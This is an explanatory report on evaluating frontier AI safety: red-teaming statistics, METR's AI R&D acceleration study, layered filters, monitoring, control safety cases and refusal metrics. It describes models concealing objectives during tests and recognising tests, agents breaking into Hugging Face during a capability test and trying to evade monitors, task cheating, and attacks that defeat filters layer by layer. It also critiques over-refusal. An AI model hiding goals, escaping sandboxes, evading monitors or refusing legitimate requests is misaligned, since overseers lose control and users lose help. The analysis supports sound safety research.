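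Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of experts gets dangerous output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If that team gets none from a model that had a 10% chance of being dangerous, the chance falls to 1.2%. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence at a harm rate of one in 1,000. But if the team also gets dangerous output from 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the chance only to 6.9%. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a company reports only how often attacks succeed.

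Counting prompts can overstate how much testing a company has done. An expert who tries 100 prompts, each based on the reply to the one before, has run one campaign, not 100 independent tests. Benchmarks also often contain groups of nearly identical prompts. If 520 prompts came in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group, they would provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

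Kaur assumed the harm rates instead of measuring them, so these calculations show what a test of a given size could establish, not how safe any model is. They also apply only to prompts like those in the test. When Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks to 9,089 real chatbot requests, the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. The benchmark prompts may resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

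Company reports often omit the numbers needed for these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine public documents, Kaur found only one harm rate for which the company gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials.

### Claims that behaviour can't verify

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests, however large, cannot verify some safety claims. They accept that such tests can show that a capability is present, and can often put limits on bias or on narrow abilities. But governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. Behavioural tests cannot provide this evidence, because a model that conceals an objective throughout a test produces the same record as a model without one.

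This argument holds for a model that hides its objective perfectly. A model that hides it imperfectly might sometimes reveal it, so a clean result is still some evidence, though nobody knows how much. The argument is therefore strongest for very capable models and weaker for those that often reveal their objective.

Seth and Sankarapu also want evaluators to examine the network's internals. They cite a study in which simple classifiers, trained on a model's activations, caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They admit that interpretability is not yet mature enough to verify the most serious claims, and most outside evaluators lack the access it requires.

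### From "it can't" to "we can't rule it out"

Developers began to apply safeguards as a precaution when their tests could no longer show that a model was below a threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It added stronger security for the model's weights, and filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, as it had been able to do for every earlier model, but it had not concluded that the model had crossed it. One piece of evidence was a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. This was below the level that Anthropic considered a significant additional risk, but close enough to that level that the company could not dismiss the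 result.

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer, as having "High" capability in biology. OpenAI called the decision precautionary and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

GPT-6 Astra began as a similar case. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. The 2025 version of the framework reserves this level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at that level. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities.

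Under a precautionary rating, a developer keeps safeguards until tests show that the model is not dangerous. This reverses the burden of proof in the inability argument, under which a developer adds safeguards when tests reveal a danger. Precaution is sensible when the possible harm is very large, but it makes the rating harder to interpret. A "high" rating can mean that the model is dangerous or that the tests are too weak to show it is harmless, and a government that needs to prepare for an attack would want to know which.

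### Has AI research doubled in speed?

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a model meets it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic makes, or expects to make, as much progress in one year as it would normally make in two. In that case, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

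Making researchers twice as productive would not be enough to double the rate of progress. Suppose half of a project's time is spent on work that AI makes four times as fast, and the other half is spent waiting for experiments that AI can't speed up. The project then takes 0.5/4 + 0.5 = 62.5% of the original time, so it is 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI made the first half instantaneous, the project would only be twice as fast.

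Staff also tend to overestimate the help they get. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses, with low confidence, that AI was speeding up Anthropic employees' work by a factor of about 1.55, not four. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One complaint was that the staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

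Anthropic's next report, in August, stated that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

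According to Zvi, Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5. The card did not find that the pace had doubled, though its estimate doesn't rule that out. A later card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, put the figure at 1.7.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR had been studying the question inside Anthropic since August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks there. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and the use of AI.

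On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher than the Haiku card's because METR included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. Anyone looking only at released models would have missed some of the acceleration.

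The interval includes values above and below two, so the index alone isn't enough to determine whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's estimate also depends on the method, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

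METR reached its overall estimate of about two (plausibly 1.3 to 3) by comparing recent progress on well-specified tasks with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this figure very uncertain.

In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani relay METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Infobae adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. This matters for the threshold because, under its policy, Anthropic also compares current progress with its fastest sustained progress without AI's help. But METR's estimate could soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

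In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate which ones relied on redacted material. METR also warns that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers might still have disagreed even if all of it had been published.

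In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a serious reason for secrecy, but the secrecy also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous to publish.

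### Crossing a threshold on a forecast

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. These judgments are compatible because the threshold is meant as an early warning. Zinner notes that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it in July. According to Zvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not take part in the study, concluded after reading it that Anthropic had since crossed the threshold.

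On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but that this was uncertain. The next day, it told investors in a stock-market filing that the threshold had been met. According to the filing, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

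Relying on expectations is reasonable here because benchmark scores measure only existing models, and by the time they show that progress has doubled, the research behind it is months old. An earlier version of the filing acknowledged that Anthropic had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But a decision based on forecasts is even harder for outsiders to check. The filing doesn't identify the future models or give the acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and Anthropic had redacted forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's study.

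### What outside evaluators can check

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, written by over 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. One reason is that more models can now distinguish tests from real use. An interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), warned that red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) had missed various faults and can miss harms that arise only once many people use a system.

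Outside evaluators can't close this gap, but they can catch mistakes that a developer has missed or has an interest in overlooking. Some, such as the non-profit SecureBio, test models in fields where they have expertise. Evaluators can also check a company's data and reasoning, as METR did at Anthropic. METR found that the public August report understated the acceleration, which no benchmark could have revealed.

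Researchers' findings can also be reassuring. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat on tasks, they don't do it to pursue a long-term goal.

But evaluators often have too little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed to test GPT-6 Astra in five business days and got four, so it reduced the scope of its assessment. A voluntary standard for evaluators, AEF-1, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Rushing lowers the share of dangerous models that a test catches, so finding no danger in four days is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in 20.

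Evaluators' independence is another problem. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it gets free use of their models, shares a research centre with some of their staff, and has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Anthropic has given the consulting firm Accenture employee-like access to evaluate it, but Accenture also helps Anthropic sell its products to businesses. Some overlap is hard to avoid, since few people have the necessary expertise and most of them have worked with the companies before.

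According to NPR, no law requires developers to use outside evaluators, though the EU's AI Act recommends that large developers do so. Seth and Sankarapu note that a California bill, SB-1047, would have required third-party safety determinations. The governor vetoed it, and the law that replaced it, SB-53, relies on disclosure and incident reports instead.

### Missing a danger or restricting a harmless model

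A developer can make two mistakes: releasing a dangerous model with weak safeguards, or restricting a harmless one. Kaur gives a rule for balancing them. A developer should accept a clean result only if:

P(dangerous) × cost of missing a danger ≤ P(harmless) × cost of a needless restriction

In the example with 1,000 models, 20 dangerous models and 810 harmless ones passed the better test. The developer should accept a clean result from that test if missing a danger is at most about 40 times as bad as a needless restriction (810/20). With the worse test, which 60 dangerous models passed, the limit is about 13 times (810/60). For a model that might help someone start an epidemic, missing the danger could easily be thousands of times as bad, so neither test would be enough.

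A regulator who considers a missed danger 100 times as bad as a delay, and who initially thinks harm rates of one in 100 and one in 200 are equally likely, would need 915 prompts without a harmful response to conclude that the rate is the lower one. Distinguishing one in 10,000 from one in 20,000 in the same way would take 92,097 prompts.

But false alarms are common even with a fairly good test. The better test flags 80 dangerous models and 90 harmless ones, so more than half of the models it flags are harmless. A stricter version might catch 95% of dangerous models but also flag 40% of harmless ones. Only 0.9% of the models with clean results would then be dangerous, but the developer would restrict 360 harmless models instead of 90.

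These restrictions do harm. A hospital may lose a model that helps with its research, or a company may be unable to use one to find flaws in its own network before criminals do. If the developer rates every new model "High", its staff and customers may also stop taking the rating seriously.

The errors also differ in how easily a developer can correct them. A developer can lift an unnecessary filter in an afternoon, but it can't recall weights that it has published or instructions that a user has already copied. This favours caution at first, particularly when better tests are only weeks away. But some safeguards burden users more than others. Blocking detailed questions about a few dangerous viruses would inconvenience relatively few people, so even a 2.4% chance of danger could justify it. The same chance might not justify withholding the whole model from every hospital.

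## How should safeguards be designed when capabilities are uncertain?

A developer often can't tell whether a model needs a safeguard, but it can choose safeguards that still work if its estimate of the model's capabilities is wrong. The main options are to act early, to combine several kinds of protection, to release the model gradually, and to write down the argument for safety so that others can criticize it. Some researchers hope eventually to replace much of this with mathematical proof.

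### Safety margins

Engineers don't know the heaviest load a bridge will ever carry, so they build it to hold much more than they expect. The equivalent for AI is to add safeguards before a model reaches the level of ability that people fear. The margin has to cover how much ability could grow before the developer tests again and finishes building the safeguards. If ability doubles every d months, tests are T months apart and the safeguards take B months to build, then:

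level at which to act = feared level / 2^((T + B)/d)

The more often a developer tests its models, the smaller the safety margin it needs. Suppose a developer wants safeguards ready before its models can carry out cyberattacks that would take an expert 40 hours. It tests every six months, needs two months to build safeguards, and expects the length of the attacks its models can carry out to double every four months. Eight months could pass between one test and the completion of safeguards prompted by the next, enough time for that length to double twice. The developer should therefore start building safeguards when a test shows that a model can carry out 10-hour attacks. If it tested every two months, it could wait until 20 hours. For comparison, Anthropic's policy provides for a report on its overall risks every three to six months, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling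 Policy v3*.

The margin fails if growth is faster than expected. With a three-month doubling time, a model that had a 10-hour horizon at one test would have a horizon of about 63 hours eight months later. The margin can also fail because of errors in the test. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but its interval ran up to 66. To allow for an error that large, a developer would have to act at under two hours instead of 10, and would restrict many harmless models. A margin based on steady growth also can't cover an ability that appears suddenly.

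Although safety margins can be expensive, they can also save money. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the most advanced ones, starts with cheap preliminary tests and includes "pre-hazard" thresholds in addition to those for hazardous abilities. A small company can then postpone expensive trials until a model gets near the dangerous range.

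A threshold also does nothing unless the developer respects it. thezvi expects Anthropic's policy to have some influence on the company, but he points out that Anthropic can change it at any time, and he doesn't consider any of it a binding commitment.

### Layers of protection

A developer that can't trust any one safeguard can use several, so that a dangerous request or action has to get past all of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company changes its combination of safeguards as a model moves from research to use by staff and then by the public. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how the model will behave, it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. Once the model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls built into the product.

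The benefit of layers depends on whether they fail on the same things. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of dangerous requests. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1³, or 1 request in 1,000. Now suppose that half of each filter's misses are requests that all three miss. These make up 5% of dangerous requests. Each filter also misses another 5% independently, which is about 5.3% of the remaining requests, so the total that gets through is:

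0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501

About 5% of dangerous requests now get through, which is 50 times as many as before. Adding a fourth filter that misses the same requests would hardly help, but a filter that is worse overall and catches half of the requests the others all miss would cut the total to about 2.5%.

Software engineers found shared failures long before language models existed. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but they failed on the same test cases far more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. Programmers who had not copied each other made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

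Language models have the same weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies made them. This is a problem for any developer that uses one language model to check another.

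An attacker can also defeat layers one at a time. In *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), researchers built a system with one filter on requests and another on answers. Existing attacks never succeeded against it on a set of clearly harmful requests. The researchers then developed a separate trick for each layer, and the combined attack succeeded 71% of the time. That figure is for a research system and doesn't apply to any company's product, but it shows how misleading it can be to multiply the filters' miss rates together.

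Some failures affect tests and safeguards at once. According to Kumari, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may understand its tests and monitoring better than its researchers believe. A model with that understanding could pass a safety test and also avoid the monitor meant to catch it if the test was wrong.

Companies can also forget to switch a safeguard on. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for 133 million chats on platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that this had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the chats were short. But it concluded that other gaps of this kind were more likely than it had thought, and raised its rating of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

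Layered safeguards are most useful when they work in different ways. An attacker who disguises a request in code may fool two filters that both read text, but the disguise won't get around a rule that only approved laboratories can use the model for virology.

### Staged access and monitoring

Ordinary use soon reveals failures that are too rare to show up in most tests. If an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, and 500 employees each give it 20 tasks a day, it will happen about once a day. Staged access uses this by giving a model to a few people first, then to more if nothing serious goes wrong.

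OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on one problem for a long time. When a small number of OpenAI's staff used it, it failed in new ways that the company's tests had not captured, and OpenAI suspended access. The company turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment, and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access, with more ways for users to see and control what the model was doing.

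Staged access can work without an accurate forecast of what the model can do, but only if the early failures are small enough to recover from. It can't help once a developer has published the model's weights.

Monitoring has to be fast as well as accurate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system in which small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If its staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the work.

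Those limits allow an agent to keep running for up to an hour after the first sign of trouble before it is paused. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Most of the delay now comes from noticing a problem and deciding what it means. An agent that can do a day's programming in minutes could do a lot of damage in an hour, so the most dangerous actions need a barrier that works without a human decision.

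Incident reporting can help companies learn from each other's failures. OpenAI (2026) has published a governance framework that explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* mentions a standard procedure for investigating incidents and reporting them outside the company. But companies can report only the failures they know about, and Anthropic learned of a second failure on its contractor platforms from an outside tip.

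### Safeguards for the tests themselves

In July 2026, during a capability test run by OpenAI, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Testers run such tests to find out whether a model has a dangerous ability, and they often turn off its usual safeguards to do so. The test environment therefore has to be secure enough to contain a model that has the ability, even if the testers don't expect the model to have it.

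OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to escape, which tests whether the barriers hold against current abilities. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access and began monitoring web-search tests in real time.

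Testing an agent in a sandbox makes the results less informative. An agent that can't use the internet may fail at a task it could do in ordinary use, and agents can more easily recognise an artificial environment as a test. Developers can reduce this problem by building realistic copies of websites and services inside the sandbox, but the copies take time to build and are never complete.

### Safety cases

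A developer with many safeguards still has to decide whether they are enough. To do this, it can use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so a safety case doesn't have to prove that harm is impossible.

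In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and its guidelines are a list of good practices. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives many of the details. They could support the claim "this training run is acceptably unlikely to cause serious harm" like this:

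| Supporting claim | Evidence from OpenAI's guidelines | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to try anything harmful | Reviews of training data, graders that penalise cheating, alignment tests | The model behaves well only when it recognises a test |
| If it tries, it can't get out of the sandbox | Attacks on the sandbox by versions of the model saved during training | The finished model is better at escaping than those versions |
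| If it gets out, people will stop it in time | Live monitoring, alerts to a person on call, automatic pauses | The monitor misses the escape or reacts too late |

Laying out the argument like this shows what each piece of evidence is for. If the developer loses confidence in its alignment tests, it can see that the whole case depends on the sandbox and the monitor. The guidelines also include records that nobody can alter, blocking thresholds for how often a model recognises tests, and a rule that automated graders must not see the model's written reasoning. If graders rewarded reasoning that looked good, the model might learn to hide its plans, and the monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

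The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need another case for using or releasing the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi calls the full version a good aspirational list that would be far better than current practice, but he doesn't think it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries that arguments that list risks can leave out one nobody has thought of. He also wants developers to treat a harmful attempt as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it, which makes sense because the attempt reveals the model's propensity to attempt harm.

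The UK AI Security Institute has helped publish outlines of safety cases that rest on different claims. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the inability argument to cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways its model could contribute to an attack, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and shows that the model fails them even with good elicitation. Setting out these steps makes the reasoning easier to check, but the template still has all the weaknesses of the inability argument.

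*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety argument that depends less on knowing the model's intentions. Its example is an agent that works inside an AI company and might leak secret information. A red team builds versions of the agent that try to leak information and measures how often they get past the safeguards. The developer can then argue that the real agent would be unlikely to succeed even if it tried. The argument fails if the red team's versions are worse at leaking than the real agent could be, or if the safeguards work less well outside the test. The developer therefore still has to estimate how good the agent could be at leaking information, but this is much narrower than estimating everything the model could do.

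Writing a safety case can also make people overconfident. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the case had missed the dangers that caused the fire, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. OpenAI partly addresses this problem in its guidelines by asking staff to set out in advance how a training run might go wrong. The research lead, head of safety and chief scientist must also approve the run. thezvi would ideally add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management.

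### Proofs of safety

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose something much stronger in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that anyone can check.

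For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, for example, the world model would be a set of equations for how insulin changes a patient's blood sugar, and the specification would require blood sugar to stay above a safe minimum. The verifier would approve a dose only if it could prove that the dose met this requirement for every plausible starting level. The developer would not need to know how capable the network was, because the pump would reject an unsafe dose from any network.

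The main objection is that the proof applies to the world model, and the patient lives in the world. If the equations leave out exercise, an approved dose could still be dangerous when the patient goes for a run. In general:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the world model is right) + P(the world model is wrong)

If a proof limits the risk to one in a million assuming the world model is correct, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, we can conclude only that the overall risk is at most about 1%. An attacker would increase the risk by looking for whatever the model omits.

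Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that world models are hard to build, but argue that a model can represent its own uncertainty, for example by including many possible patients, and that experts can inspect its assumptions, which they can't do with a network's weights. This argument is convincing for pumps, computer chips and other systems whose surroundings engineers understand, but much less so for a general chatbot. Proving that an answer about chemistry will never help a poisoner would require a trustworthy model of what millions of people know and might do next.

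### Measuring the safeguards

All of these designs except proof depend on measuring how well the safeguards work, and proof depends on checking the world model. In November 2026, Anthropic published recommendations on safety evaluations, including one to stop relying on refusal rates, the share of harmful requests that a model declines.

Anthropic wants developers to measure both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first measure and be useless. Suppose one model refuses all of 100 harmful requests and all of 100 harmless ones, while another refuses 97 of the harmful requests and 4 of the harmless ones. A test that used only harmful requests would rank the first model higher.

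Refusing can also do harm. Anthropic gives the example of a person in crisis who mentions suicide. A model that declines to talk scores well but leaves the person without support or directions to human help. In biology and cybersecurity, the best response is often to help with the legitimate part of a request and leave out the details that would help an attacker. A scorer who can choose only between "refused" and "complied" cannot record such a response. A refusal rate also treats all harmful requests alike, so a model that refuses 99 requests for insults and answers one about a nerve agent scores 99%.

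Tests that use single questions also miss failures that emerge over a whole conversation. Business Standard describes an example in which a user pretends to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question seems harmless, but together they reveal a plan for a romance scam. Anthropic tests for this by having another AI model play the user, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point. This is much stricter than judging each response separately. A model with a 2% chance of responding badly to each message would have an 18% chance of doing so at least once over ten messages, if the chances were independent. The real figure could be higher if the user adapts to each reply.

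Models can perform very differently in longer tests. According to hugobowne, Claude Opus 4.6 responded appropriately in 64% of multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, and Claude Mythos Preview in 94%. In the other nine risk categories, Mythos Preview did about as well as earlier models. An average over all ten categories would have hidden most of this improvement.

The graders need testing too, because an AI judge may prefer longer answers or answers from its own company's models, or may accept a dangerous answer because it includes a warning. NAAIMES and Anthropic both recommend checking AI judges against people, and Anthropic wants developers to publish how often the judges and people agree. It also wants developers to state how uncertain their results are, and to separate tests that observe a model's behaviour from experiments that show whether a safeguard changed it.

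Developers should also test a safeguard where people will use it. For example, Anthropic warns against using results from its programming interface to judge the risk of a consumer chatbot. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Claude Fable 5's filters flagged a question in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Only a separate log recorded the switch, so a tester who didn't check it could attribute the older model's answers to Fable 5.

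Monitors also need to be tested against attacks. OpenAI has tested its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable them. By the rule of three, a monitor that catches all of 100 staged incidents could still miss up to about 3% of similar ones, and possibly many more of a kind that nobody staged. Outside assessors can help by designing incidents that the developer didn't expect. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, including Apollo Research, which will examine whether the company's safeguards would detect a model that secretly worked against the company.

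### The cost of precaution

Opponents of heavy precaution can point to OpenAI's experience. In August, the company told Help Net Security's readers that meeting its new security standards had caused significant costs and delays to its research, and that many projects were still waiting for secure environments. Its monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the work it monitors. Smaller companies and universities may be much less able to afford such measures, which would leave the field to a few large developers.

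Safeguards can also slow safety research. The filters on Claude Fable 5 stopped outside evaluators from getting its answers to some questions on biology, cybersecurity and AI engineering. A developer can reduce this problem by giving approved researchers fuller access, but it then has to decide which researchers to trust.

These drawbacks are a better reason to choose precautions carefully, for example by putting the strictest controls only on models that might be dangerous, than to go without precautions, because a serious accident could be far worse than using 20% more computation. The disagreement is largely about how likely such an accident is, which nobody can yet measure well.

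### Making society more resilient

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should prioritise resilience over trying to keep powerful AI from people who would misuse it. A model often lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. For example, a fraudster and a marketing department may ask for the same persuasive email. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where the attack arrives: email filters, secure browsers and banks that check unusual payments.

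This approach handles one kind of uncertainty very well, because nobody has to know in advance what a model can do. An email filter that blocks fraud, for example, works whether the fraudster used a closed model, a stolen one or no AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting AI concentrates it in a few companies, which makes society more vulnerable if one of them fails.

The case for resilience is less convincing where defence is slow or expensive. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but developing a vaccine and giving it to billions of people takes much longer, even in an emergency. Governments also couldn't choose what to prepare for without some idea of which abilities were coming. If a model might help start an epidemic, it makes sense to restrict it while people build the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is much stronger for spam and ordinary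 fraud.

### Slowing development

Another response is to slow development until measurement and safeguards catch up. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and these limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grows. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor the models, as in Pachocki's proposal for perplexity limits. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

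Slowing AI development gives testers more time to work on every measurement problem, including those they have not discovered. But the pauses so far have been short. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training, and in September OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incident. If time horizons double every four months, they increase by about 30% in six weeks. That increase is small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements, and building a new set of long tasks takes longer than six weeks.

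A longer pause would need rivals to take part. OpenAI says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Its proposal doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Critics can also object that measurement may never catch up, since much of what testers learn about advanced models comes only from testing them. Supporters would have to say which results would justify resuming, such as a monitor that reliably catches staged escapes by the strongest existing model. Without such a condition, a company could end the pause whenever it became expensive.
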